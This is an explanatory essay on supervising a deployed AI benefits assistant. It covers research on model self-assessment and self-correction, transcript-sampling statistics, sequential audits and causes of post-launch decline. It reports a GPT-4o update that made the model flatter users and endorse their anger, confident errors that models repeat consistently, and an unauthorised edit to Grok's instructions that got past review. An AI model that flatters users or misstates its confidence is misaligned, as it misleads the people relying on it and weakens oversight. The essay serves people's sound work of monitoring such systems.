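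The researchers present this as a test of missing clinical information, but they removed the correct answer from the options and left the patient's details intact. A model could reasonably conclude that it had enough information and that none of the remaining options was right, but it had no way to say so. In another part of the study, they added warnings that details might be missing, and counted it as a failure when confidence hardly changed. There was little reason for confidence to fall, though, because the questions were complete and accuracy stayed about the same.

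The first experiment still has a close parallel in advice work. A claimant may ask about a situation the guidance does not cover, or the search may return passages that look relevant but do not contain the rule. If the operator measured calibration on questions the guidance clearly answers, the result is weak evidence of calibration in these cases.

### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

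*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) summarises the short history of asking models to check their own work. In 2023, a method called Self-Refine had models draft an answer, criticise it and revise it, and another, Reflexion, added written feedback between attempts. In 2024, Jie Huang and colleagues reported that models could not reliably correct reasoning errors without outside feedback, such as a test that the answer had to pass.

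Li separates self-correction into three abilities: detecting that an answer is wrong, locating the first faulty step, and producing a correct answer. Li had three older models attempt 500 of the harder problems from a set of school mathematics questions. For each wrong answer, Li asked the model whether its solution was correct and, separately, asked it to check and fix the solution. Some runs included a hint about where the error was, and others allowed up to three rounds of checking and solving again.

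| Model | Wrong answers | Detected | Repaired, no hint | Repaired, with hint | Repaired within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% | 61% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo detected most of its errors but repaired only about a quarter of them in one attempt. Claude 3 Haiku detected only a tenth of its errors but repaired a slightly larger share than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, presumably because solving a problem again sometimes gives the right answer even when the model has not found the mistake in its first attempt.

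Li also concludes that stronger models make "deeper" errors that are harder to repair. The evidence is weak because it rests on 30 errors by DeepSeek-Chat, and the 95% confidence interval for that model's repair rate (6% to 35%) includes the other two models' rates. Li states that hints hurt every model, but DeepSeek-Chat repaired eight errors with a hint and only five without one.

The models produced the hints themselves. Li did not score whether the hints pointed to the right step, and they may often have been wrong. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that when a model reasons in continuous text, it tends to place its error later than where it occurred. If the model restarts from that later point, it keeps the original mistake. Models located errors better when they reasoned in separate, marked steps.

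The table covers only wrong answers, which is a more serious gap for anyone considering self-checks in a live service. A model that called every solution incorrect would score 100% for detection. In the terms used for reviewers, Li measured sensitivity but not specificity. The gap also matters for repair, because a model told to check a correct answer may replace it with a wrong one. Suppose the benefits assistant is wrong in 500 of its 10,000 weekly conversations, and a self-check repairs 27% of those, or 135. If the check also spoils 2% of the 9,500 correct conversations, it creates 190 new errors, more than it repairs. It would reduce total errors only if it spoiled fewer than about 1.4% of the correct conversations.

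Three rounds of checking have the same weakness. They helped two of the models a lot in Li's experiment, but the researcher knew that every starting answer was wrong and could tell when a right one appeared. The operators of a live service don't have that information. Rechecking also can't help when the source itself is wrong. If the assistant used an out-of-date page, comparing its answer with that page again will confirm the mistake.

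An operator might instead ask the model why it went wrong. Lee's study, published in October 2026, also tested this by revealing the true ages after 603 of the matching sessions and asking the model to explain its choices. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations. Of its 114 explanations, 68 contained a form of the word "stereotype" and 108 opened by thanking the user. In the plain version of the task, it had the lowest accuracy of the six models (23%, where guessing would give 33%) and the highest average confidence (88%).

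The study does not show that DeepSeek V4 failed to learn, because each session started afresh and the model had no chance to apply what it had written. Lee also counted words and did not judge whether the explanations were correct. The study's narrower finding is that a model can produce a fluent and plausible diagnosis while judging badly. If an operator asked the benefits assistant why it had told a carer that any earnings rule out the payment, it might well reply that it had overlooked the earnings limit, when the actual cause was an instruction to answer in one sentence. The model's explanation is at best a guess, and the operator still has to test it.

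### Asking the same question again

Operators can also check a model without relying on its self-reports, by asking it the same question several times and treating disagreement between the answers as a warning. Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unstable Intelligence*. They asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical wording, whether each of 719 hypotheses from marketing and management journals was true or false. They used GPT-3.5 in 2024 and GPT-5 mini in 2025, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the published finding. HealthDay (2026) covered the study in March 2026, reporting that ChatGPT had earned "a low 'D'" for judging more than 700 scientific claims.

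GPT-5 mini was right 80% of the time, up from 76.5% for GPT-3.5. The 60% in the headlines is adjusted for guessing, because a coin toss would score 50% and 80% is three-fifths of the way from there to a perfect score. Even the adjusted figure overstates the model's ability, since it was right about only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the research had *not* supported. With a score that low, it could reach 80% overall only if at least 76% of the hypotheses were supported, so a program that always answered "true" would have scored 76% or more.

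The coverage dwelt on answers that flipped between true and false. HealthDay quoted a news release in which Cicek said that in several cases the ten answers had split five to five. But the stable errors matter more for supervision. GPT-5 mini's ten answers came out as follows:

| Ten answers to the same question | Share of hypotheses |
|---|---|
| All right | 72.9% |
| Some right, some wrong | 13.2% |
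| All wrong | 13.9% |

An operator who reviewed only the cases where GPT-5 mini's repeated answers disagreed would read 13.2% of cases and pass the other 86.8%. Of the passed cases, 16% would be wrong every time (13.9 ÷ 86.8). The hypotheses that the model always got wrong account for about 70% of its wrong answers. Checking whether repeated answers agree therefore catches only errors that vary by chance, not those the model makes consistently.

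Guessing whether a journal's hypothesis held up is an unusual task, and the proportions would differ for an assistant that looks up benefit rules. If anything, consistent errors are likely to matter more for that assistant, because a wrong reference text or a bad instruction affects every attempt in the same way.

### Signals that work better

The results so far mostly concern confidence as models state it by default, but other self-reports can predict failure better. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task, including coding, mathematics, science and reading. The models then rated themselves from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including confidence, how much effort the task had taken and how able they were to do it. Effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. Choosing the best scale for each model improved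 the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10 on average over confidence alone. Effort worked best on tasks that needed reasoning, while ability and confidence worked best on recall.

The gain is real but probably somewhat overstated, because picking the best of seven scales after seeing the results favours whichever did well by luck. Averaging the seven ratings predicted failure less well than confidence did. Combining them worked only when a statistical model had learned how to weight each rating from answers already marked right or wrong. An operator could train such a model on its reviewed transcripts, so better self-reports would help it get more from human review but would still depend on that review.

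Developers can also train a model to predict its own success. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had models choose, before answering, whether to solve a problem themselves or pass it to a stronger system. They determined the right choice by having each model attempt every problem five times and checking the answers, then used reinforcement learning to reward choices that matched. In mathematics, Qwen3-4B's score for these choices rose from 0.51 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect, and the model could still solve as many problems as before. In science, the score rose from 0.42 to 0.64.

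The training method mattered a great deal. Qwen3-4B kept only 13% of its ability in mathematics when it was trained simply to imitate the correct choices. Another version, which learned from explanations written by a stronger model, was right in only 79.0% of its choices about whether to answer a problem. It would have done better by always answering, since it could solve 81.8% of the problems. Its self-knowledge looks excellent if only the totals are compared, because it chose to answer 82.4%. The version trained by reinforcement learning got 87.8% of its choices right.

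Signals from inside a model often indicate its accuracy better than anything it states. In *Distilling Self-Consistency*, Cacioli asked Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of its answers, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.55. A measure of how evenly the model spread its probabilities over possible first tokens of the reply scored 0.70, and probes of its internal activity scored between 0.62 and 0.84. The paper also reports 0.999 for a signal based on ten repeated answers, but that signal is the number of correct answers among the ten, so computing it requires the answer key.

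Cacioli then tried to train the model to state what these signals contained. The preregistered experiment failed, and the AUROC fell to 0.51. The training set included only questions for which the model's most common answer was right, so nearly every example taught it to state high confidence. A second attempt included questions that the model got wrong, and the AUROC rose to 0.77. After this training, the model stated only two confidence values. Answers with 95% confidence were right 77% of the time, and answers with 5% confidence were right 22% of the time. Its accuracy on trivia also fell, from 57.2% to 49.7%. The second attempt was not planned in advance, so it needs repeating before anybody relies on it.

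These studies are evidence that a model's self-assessment has some value and can be improved. However, most of the gains require either access to the model's internals or a set of questions with known answers. An operator renting a commercial model usually lacks access to the internals and builds up the set of questions by reviewing transcripts.

### Ordering transcripts by confidence

A signal that is too weak to certify an answer can still help an operator decide what to read first. Suppose that the benefits assistant gives each of its 10,000 weekly conversations a high or low confidence rating, and that the true error rate is 5%:

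| Confidence | Conversations | Wrong | Error rate | Hours to read all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9,000 | 180 | 2% | 900 |
| Low | 1,000 | 320 | 32% | 100 |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 1,000 |

Reviewers who read the whole low-confidence group spend 100 hours and see 320 wrong conversations. A random selection of 1,000 would contain about 50. For finding errors to correct, reading low-confidence conversations is therefore more than six times as productive per hour as reading a random selection.

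The other 9,000 conversations still contain 180 wrong answers, 36% of the total. An operator that cleared them without reading them would let through more than 9,000 confident errors a year. Some of these errors may be the most harmful, if claimants are less likely to question an answer that sounds certain.

The example also assumes a fairly good signal. With only two levels of confidence, the AUROC is

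AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of wrong answers rated low − share of right answers rated low)

In this example, 64% of wrong answers and about 7% of right ones get a low rating, which gives a score of 0.78. Gemma 3 4B scored about the same after its second round of training, up from 0.55 at the start. If a signal with a score of 0.55 sorted the same conversations into groups of the same size, the low-confidence group would hold only about 100 of the 500 errors, leaving about 400 in the high-confidence group.

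The operator cannot tell from the ratings alone which of these situations it is in. It also has to keep reading some high-confidence conversations, because their 2% error rate can change. Suppose the earnings limit for a benefit rises at the start of a week and nobody updates the reference text. If 300 of that week's high-confidence conversations depend on the limit and would otherwise have been right, the number of wrong answers in that group increases from 180 to 480, and the assistant states the old limit as confidently as before. Reviewers who read only the low-confidence group would find the usual 320 errors and miss the change.

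## How many transcripts to read, and which ones

If an operator reads 74 randomly chosen conversations and finds no errors, it can be fairly confident that its error rate is below 5%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, it would have to read more than 3,700 and again find none. Both figures assume that reviewers catch 80% of errors. The required number depends on the rate the operator wants to rule out and on how many errors its reviewers miss, but hardly at all on how many conversations the assistant handles.

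### When the sample contains no errors

Suppose the true error rate is p and the reviewers' sensitivity is s. The chance that a randomly chosen transcript is wrong and the reviewer marks it is p × s, so the chance that one reading turns up no error is 1 − p × s. Over n independent readings, the chance of finding nothing is (1 − p × s)ⁿ. The operator wants n to be large enough that an error rate of p would rarely produce a clean sample. If "rarely" means at most one time in 20, then

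(1 − p × s)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p × s)

| Error rate to rule out | Transcripts needed, sensitivity 1 | Sensitivity 0.8 | Sensitivity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 2.5% | 119 | 149 | 239 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 | 5,990 |

At 6 minutes each, 74 transcripts take the benefits service 7.4 hours and 3,744 take 374 hours.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used this reasoning to plan how many records of AI test runs to check for faults in the tests. Their targets for ruling out a 5% rate, about 75 records for human graders and 120 for automated ones, match the table. Their targets for 2.5% are too low. They give 199 records for a sensitivity of 0.5 and 99 for perfect graders, but the formula gives 239 and 119. The printed numbers fit a limit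 of 3%. At a sensitivity of 0.5 and an error rate of 2.5%, an operator that stopped at 199 records would have an 8% chance of finding no errors, instead of the intended 5%.

The formula also assumes no false alarms. Mohl and colleagues justify this by having people verify every apparent fault before it counts. Without that check, if reviewers wrongly mark 5% of correct transcripts, even a flawless assistant has only a 2% chance of getting through 74 readings unmarked. A second reviewer who removes false alarms still can't recover errors that the first one missed. If the second reviewer sometimes clears a real error, the whole procedure becomes less sensitive and the operator has to read more transcripts.

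After a clean sample, the operator can also calculate the highest error rate that remains plausible, roughly 3/(n × s). For 400 clean transcripts and a sensitivity of 0.8, this is about 0.9%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends that AI developers publish this upper limit instead of just reporting that they observed no harmful outputs. With perfect detection, 520 clean trials give an upper limit of 0.57%, or about one in 174.

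### When the sample contains errors

Suppose the reviewers read 400 random transcripts and confirm 12 errors. The best single estimate of the error rate is 3%, but another 400 from the same week might well have contained 8 errors or 17. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of error rates reasonably compatible with the sample.

The simplest formula adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed rate. It works badly when errors are few. With no errors at all it gives a range from zero to zero, as if the operator had proved the assistant perfect. The Wilson interval avoids this by moving the centre of the range slightly towards 50% and widening it:

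centre = (r + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)

where z is 1.96. For 12 errors in 400 it runs from 1.7% to 5.2%, which means that between about 170 and 520 of the week's 10,000 conversations contained a materially wrong answer. Precision is expensive, because halving the width takes about four times as much reading:

| Transcripts read | Errors found | 95% Wilson interval | Reviewer hours |
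|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 1.0% to 8.5% | 10 |
| 400 | 12 | 1.7% to 5.2% | 40 |
| 1,600 | 48 | 2.3% to 4.0% | 160 |

These intervals cover only the errors that reviewers found. If reviewers miss one error in five, dividing the estimate and its range by 0.8 raises the estimate from 3% to 3.75% and the range to between 2.2% and 6.5%. The uncertainty is a little greater than this range shows, because the share of errors that reviewers catch is also an estimate.

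Many sample-size calculators take a margin of error as input and assume that the share being measured is 50%, the value that requires the largest sample. In *Accelerating Discovery* (2025), researchers used this method to check a language model that screened academic sources, and calculated that they needed 368 of 8,482 sources for a margin of 5 percentage points. The same formula gives 370 for the benefits assistant's 10,000 conversations. A 5-point margin would be useless for an error rate near 3%, but the margin shrinks as the share moves away from 50%, and at that rate it is under 2 points. A bigger problem is that a sample large enough to estimate the overall rate may contain very few of the cases that matter. The screening model voted "yes" on only 11 of the 368 sources, too few to show how reliable its "yes" votes were.

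### Random and segmented samples

The calculations so far assume that every conversation has the same chance of selection. An operator can arrange this by numbering the week's conversations and having a program pick numbers at random. Taking the first few hundred from the log does not give every conversation an equal chance. For *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a researcher checked an automated grader's labels on the first rows of each sample instead of a fresh random draw. In one sample, the first 22 rows held five of the seven genuine cases, a rate of 23% against 8.1% for the whole sample. The paper warns that the grader's perfect score on the rows checked is not representative.

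Reading in batches causes a related problem, because conversations from the same hour or the same user tend to share faults. Statisticians account for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the batch size and ρ measures how alike the conversations within a batch are. It can be large even when ρ is small. Kaur, who applies it to test questions built from shared templates, gives a design effect of 3.4 for batches of 25 with ρ at 0.1. If the benefits service read 16 such batches, or 400 conversations, it would learn about as much as from 118 conversations sampled separately (400 / 3.4).

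Errors and transcripts also have to be counted in the same unit. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal for 4 of 328 prompts. But the company drew five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not publish how many of those were harmful. Kaur points out that readers therefore cannot work out how often a user would have received a harmful response.

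Even a random sample contains few conversations from small segments. Suppose 300 of the benefits assistant's weekly conversations are in Welsh. A random sample of 400 would include about 12 of them. If the assistant got 10% of its Welsh conversations wrong, there would be a 28% chance that all 12 were correct.

The operator can avoid this by drawing a fixed number of transcripts from each segment, but the reading time adds up. Ruling out a 5% error rate separately in ten segments takes 740 transcripts, or 74 hours. A segment can also pass by luck. If the error rate were exactly 5% in all ten, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one produced a clean sample.

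The extra reading can be worth it, because an overall figure may hide large differences. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, examined a system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from hospital notes. Experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, such as housing and substance use, giving 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, but agreement across categories ranged from 58% for identifying high-priority patients to 100% for the date of last substance use.

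Agreement was below 83% in 11 of the 28 categories. If the true figure were 88% in every category, chance would put only about three that low, so most of the variation is probably real. The figures for individual categories are much less certain. With 81 notes, an observed agreement of 58% has a 95% interval of 47% to 68%, and even the perfect score is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to 3.6%.

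### Samples aimed at likely errors

Low stated confidence and a user asking the same question twice are both reasons to read a conversation first. A sample chosen by such signs of risk overstates the error rate unless the operator corrects for the selection.

Suppose a rule flags 1,000 of the benefits assistant's 10,000 weekly conversations, and reviewers read 200 from each group:

| Group | Conversations | Read | Errors found | Error rate | Estimated errors in the group |
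|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 10% | 100 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 180 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 24 | | 280 |

The raw rate is 24 errors in 400 transcripts, or 6%, but the correct estimate is 280 in 10,000, or 2.8%. Another way to reach this estimate is to weight each transcript by the inverse of its chance of selection, which statisticians call Horvitz–Thompson weighting. Reviewers read one in five of the flagged conversations, so each stands for 5, and one in 45 of the others, so each stands for 45. With 20 errors in the flagged group and 4 in the other, the total is 20 × 5 + 4 × 45 = 280.

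The four errors among the unflagged conversations therefore account for most of the estimate. A fifth error would have raised it to 3.25%. The Wilson interval for 4 errors in 200 conversations is 0.8% to 5.0%, so the unflagged group could plausibly contain between 70 and 450 conversations with errors.

How the operator should divide its reading depends on whether it mainly wants to find errors or to measure how common they are. If the error rates in the example are right, 400 readings would give these results on average:

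| Flagged conversations read | Unflagged conversations read | Errors found | Approximate margin on the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 40 | No estimate possible |
| 200 | 200 | 24 | ±1.8 points |
| 77 | 323 | 14 | ±1.5 points |
| 40 (as in a random sample) | 360 | 11 | ±1.6 points |

The third row divides the sample between flagged and unflagged transcripts using the statistician Jerzy Neyman's rule for getting the most precise overall estimate. Here, the result is barely more precise than that of a random sample. The flags are far more useful for finding errors than for estimating how common they are, and if reviewers read no unflagged transcripts, weighting cannot correct the overall estimate.

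A test on translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, shows the same effect in real data. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, had three language models translate 15,493 passages each, and ranked the 46,479 translations by a rough risk score. The score was based on how unusual the passage was, how far the translation differed from the other two, and how far it seemed to depart from the source. A panel of three other models, which could consult a human translation, then judged 3,000 of them:

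| Position in the risk ranking | Translations | Judged | Major errors | Estimated major errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500 | 500 | 500 | 28.0% | 140 |
| Rest of the top fifth | 8,796 | 500 | 4.6% | 405 |
| Second fifth | 9,296 | 500 | 3.4% | 316 |
| Third fifth | 9,296 | 500 | 1.4% | 130 |
| Fourth fifth | 9,296 | 500 | 2.2% | 205 |
| Bottom fifth | 9,295 | 500 | 1.8% | 167 |

The raw rate of major errors in the sample was 6.9%, and the weighted estimate for all the translations was 2.9% (95% interval 2.3% to 3.5%). Someone who read only the top 500 would have found errors in more than a quarter of them and missed about 90% of all the errors.

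Metzger found a much better signal by having three models score each translation without seeing the human version. The 10% of translations they scored as riskiest contained 81.6% of the major errors in the judged set. But the same three models had served on the panel that decided what counted as a major error, so some of this success may come from the models missing the same errors in both roles. The scores were still the best signal when Metzger compared them with 500 of his own judgments.

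Targeted samples distort other figures too, including precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly bad. For *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues started from over a million simulated bank transactions, of which 0.12% were illicit. They kept all 1,251 illicit transactions and only twice as many legitimate ones. A program that flagged every transaction would have a precision of 33.3% on this reduced set but 0.123% on the full set. Weighting recovers the full-set figure. An operator who tests an automated grader on a sample packed with known errors could overestimate its precision in the same way.

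An automated grader can also help to estimate the error rate without deciding which transcripts people read. Suppose a grader marks 8% of all 10,000 conversations as wrong. Reviewers independently read 400 at random and find 14 errors (3.5%), while the grader had marked 34 of the same 400 (8.5%). The grader's rate is 5 points too high in the sample, so the operator subtracts 5 points from its overall figure and gets 3%. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) argues that combining grader and human verdicts in this way reduces the number of human reviews needed, even when the grader agrees only modestly with people. In the most efficient version of the adjustment, a grader that accounts for 30% of the variation in the reviewers' verdicts lets them read about 30% fewer transcripts for the same precision, 280 instead of 400.

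### Letting each finding decide what to read next

A reviewer who finds a wrong answer about carers will usually read more conversations about carers and stop once the pattern seems clear. This is adaptive auditing, in which the reviewer uses each finding to decide what to read next and when to stop. It can uncover a fault much faster than a fixed sample, but it violates the assumptions behind ordinary statistical tests.

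A sample chosen by looking where errors have appeared no longer represents the traffic, and the operator usually can't correct it with weights because nobody set each transcript's chance of selection beforehand. Being able to stop at any time causes a separate problem. An ordinary test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 if the auditor runs it once, on a number of transcripts chosen beforehand. If the auditor checks at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%. An auditor who checks after every transcript and continues indefinitely is certain to get a false alarm eventually, as Zhou and colleagues note.

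Their solution is to treat the audit as a series of bets. The claim under test is that the system meets a minimum accuracy in every group above a certain size. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the claim. For each bet, the auditor chooses a group, draws a random transcript from it and judges the answer. The money is then multiplied by

probability of the result if the group is failing / probability of the result if the group just meets the minimum

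Suppose the minimum accuracy is 95% and the auditor bets that the accuracy for carers is only 80%. A wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.20/0.05, or 4. A right answer multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. If the true accuracy is exactly 95%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the accuracy is higher, the auditor loses money on average. An audit of the carers' conversations might go like this:

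| Transcripts read | Wrong so far | Auditor's money |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 15 | 3 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 4 | 32.6 |

The auditor rejects the claim when the money reaches 20. In a game that is fair or worse, a player who starts with one unit has at most one unit on average whenever they stop. At most one player in 20 can therefore ever reach 20 units, which keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. This result, known as Ville's inequality, holds for any stopping rule. The auditor can also switch from carers to housing halfway through, since each new bet is still fair at best. But the auditor has to fix each bet before seeing its result and carry any losses forward. Starting again with a fresh unit after a bad run would raise the false-alarm rate.

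Zhou and colleagues had the auditor keep adjusting the failure rate it bets on as results come in. They also had it spread its money over many possible starting points, because it may need time to find a failing group. The version with both refinements usually had the highest detection rate. In simulations with a planted fault in chemistry questions, an auditor that already knew where the fault was needed about 15 to 25 observations to detect it.

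They also tried the method on the hospital notes, with a minimum accuracy of 83%. An automated auditor began with 20 random comparisons, then chose more by predicting where the system was likely to be wrong. It had no list of weak categories, but it learned to concentrate on them by using the text of each note, the definition of the category and the results so far. The correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84. The auditor needed fewer readings than the alternatives, except for one that was given the list of weak categories in advance. This was a fairly easy test, since 11 of the 28 categories were below the minimum, and the researchers have not yet tried the method with human auditors.

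Passing such an audit is weaker evidence about a system than failing it. The method includes a second series of bets for declaring that a system has passed, but the auditor can start them only after a set number of readings. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do much better than guesswork before that point, because the next reading might still uncover a failing group. Even after it, a pass means only that the auditor found no failing group with the search strategy used. In the simulations, auditors with weak search strategies often passed systems that had a planted fault.

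### Rare, severe errors

Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 contains an error that could make somebody lose their home. The benefits assistant would make about one such error a week, and a random sample of 400 conversations would have a 4% chance of including it. By Kaur's figures, reviewers would have to read 29,956 transcripts without finding such an error to rule out a rate that high, even if they never missed one. That is three weeks' traffic and nearly 3,000 hours of reading.

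A smaller clean sample is weak evidence. Kaur measures the strength of evidence by how far a result should shift the odds between two possible error rates. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean sample of 520 divides the odds on the higher rate by about 14. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same sample only multiplies those odds by 0.77. Finding one error in the sample would multiply them by 1.54, a larger shift in the other direction. When errors are rare, one confirmed case is more informative than a clean sample of this size, and it gives the operator something to correct.

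An operator has to look for errors like these deliberately, and one way is to search the stored transcripts for topics where a mistake would do serious harm. If 150 of the week's conversations mention eviction, reviewers can read all of them in 15 hours, whereas a random sample of 400 would include about six of them. The search would miss a dangerous answer to a user who described being evicted without using the word.

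The operator can also test the assistant with difficult questions, and should ask each one many times. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that a small model, Gemma-3N-E4B, failed safety prompts about 5.5% of the time, even at the setting meant to minimise random variation. An assistant that fails a question at that rate on each attempt has an 84% chance of passing three attempts in a row.

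Results from such tests do not directly predict harm among real users. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to estimate how many failures a deployed system will produce. This estimate is right only if users ask the kinds of questions in the test. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real queries.

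Researchers can estimate very low failure rates when a computer can check the answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses importance sampling, which draws more heavily from cases where failure is likely and then reweights the results to correct for this, as in the flagged example. With an evaluation size of one million, it estimated that one model failed on 0.0254% of variants of a school mathematics problem, or about one in 3,900. A benefits service has no comparable way to check a million answers about people's individual circumstances.

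The more likely a search was to find a fault, the more it should reassure the operator when it finds nothing. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a search raises an alarm 90% of the time when a system is unsafe and 10% of the time when it is acceptable. If it raises no alarm, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, about as much as they would after 4,400 clean trials at an error rate of one in 1,000. If the search instead raised an alarm 85% of the time when the system was acceptable, raising no alarm would reduce the odds by only a third.

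The operator can estimate these rates by testing the search on copies of the assistant, some without faults and some with a deliberate one, such as an outdated eviction rule in the reference text. Each complete search counts as one trial, even if it involves a hundred questions, because the searcher chooses each question based on the last answer.

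## How often to review, and how to detect a change

An assistant's error rate can rise after it is measured, even if the operator changes nothing. Suppose a fault adds 3 percentage points to the benefits assistant's error rate just after a monthly review. It causes errors in 300 more conversations a week, or about 1,300 before the next review (300 × 52 / 12). A fault that starts at a random point in the month affects half as many by the next review, on average. That review may also miss the fault, so the delay in detecting it depends on how often the operator reviews transcripts and how many it reads each time.

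### Why an assistant gets worse after launch

Reference texts go out of date. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Di Tunno and Starr, 2026) describes a search for the cost of setting up a charity in the UK. The AI summary above the results gave the price as £40 by post or £13 online. Since 1 February 2026, the fee for incorporating a company had been £124 by post or £100 online. The main government page had the new fee, but the AI had used an unmaintained page that happened to mention charities. The summary came from a search engine, but an operator's own assistant can fail in the same way if it searches a large body of guidance. Unmaintained pages did little harm when hardly anyone read them, but AI can now use them in its answers. When the Department for Business and Trade looked for guidance pages with no owner, no update in five years and fewer than 11 views in that time,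 it immediately found 150.

Users have made similar complaints about operators' own chatbots, though the cause is less clear. The Markup's *California colleges spend millions on faulty AI systems* (2026) reports that community college chatbots often gave students inaccurate answers. According to inewsource (2026), which carried the same reporting, a student who called her college's chatbot outdated got the right answer about free food only when she mistyped the question, and reporters got the same result. Since the typo led to the right answer, the problem may be the chatbot's search rather than outdated text.

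Users also start to ask new things. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company "didn’t see as much even a year ago" and had not made a primary focus. Even at launch, real questions differ from the ones a team expects. In the GOV.UK Chat web pilot, some users got no answer because of how they phrased their questions, so the Government Digital Service let the assistant ask them to clarify.

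The same OpenAI document is mainly about an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that the company rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. It had done well in most tests and in a trial with a small number of users, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The problem was clear by 27 April, and OpenAI began a full rollback the next day. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

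Suppliers can also change a model's behaviour by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that began on 5 August 2025 and at first sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to wrongly configured servers. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.

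An operator can guard against deliberate changes by requesting a dated version of the model instead of a general name that always points to the latest one. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined the public documentation of nine model suppliers. All nine offered versioned names, but only five documented a version that customers could lock, and only two published a central list of which version each general name currently pointed to. DeepSeek, for example, had replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times since May 2024. The study measures what suppliers disclose, not how often models change. A dated version would not have prevented Anthropic's fault, which was in the servers.

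The operator's own staff can cause a decline by editing the script. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case much like the benefits assistant's one-sentence rule. To make its coding assistant less wordy, the company added an instruction limiting final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. The change passed several weeks of internal tests and went live on 16 April 2026. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

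An edit can also bypass the operator's checks. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions in the early hours of 14 May. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company said somebody had circumvented its review process for such changes.

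### Building a control chart

In both of its reports, Anthropic says it struggled at first to tell users' complaints from normal variation in feedback. An operator that reads a random sample every week has a similar problem, because the number of errors in the sample varies even when the assistant has not changed. A control chart, a tool developed by manufacturers, shows how much variation to expect. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes how these charts are used to monitor medical AI.

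The benefits service can build one as follows:

1. It estimates the normal error rate, p, from several weeks of reviews. Here p is 3%, or 12 errors in a weekly sample of 400.
2. It calculates how much the weekly rate varies by chance. The standard deviation, or sigma, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of transcripts. This gives √(0.03 × 0.97 / 400), or 0.85 percentage points.
3. It sets an upper limit three sigmas above the normal rate, the convention that University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives for charts of proportions. The limit is 3% + 3 × 0.85%, or about 5.6%.
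4. It plots each week's rate and investigates when one exceeds the limit. Since 5.6% of 400 is just over 22, 23 errors raise an alarm.

The binomial distribution gives the exact chance of an alarm in any week:

q = Σ C(400, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 23 to 400

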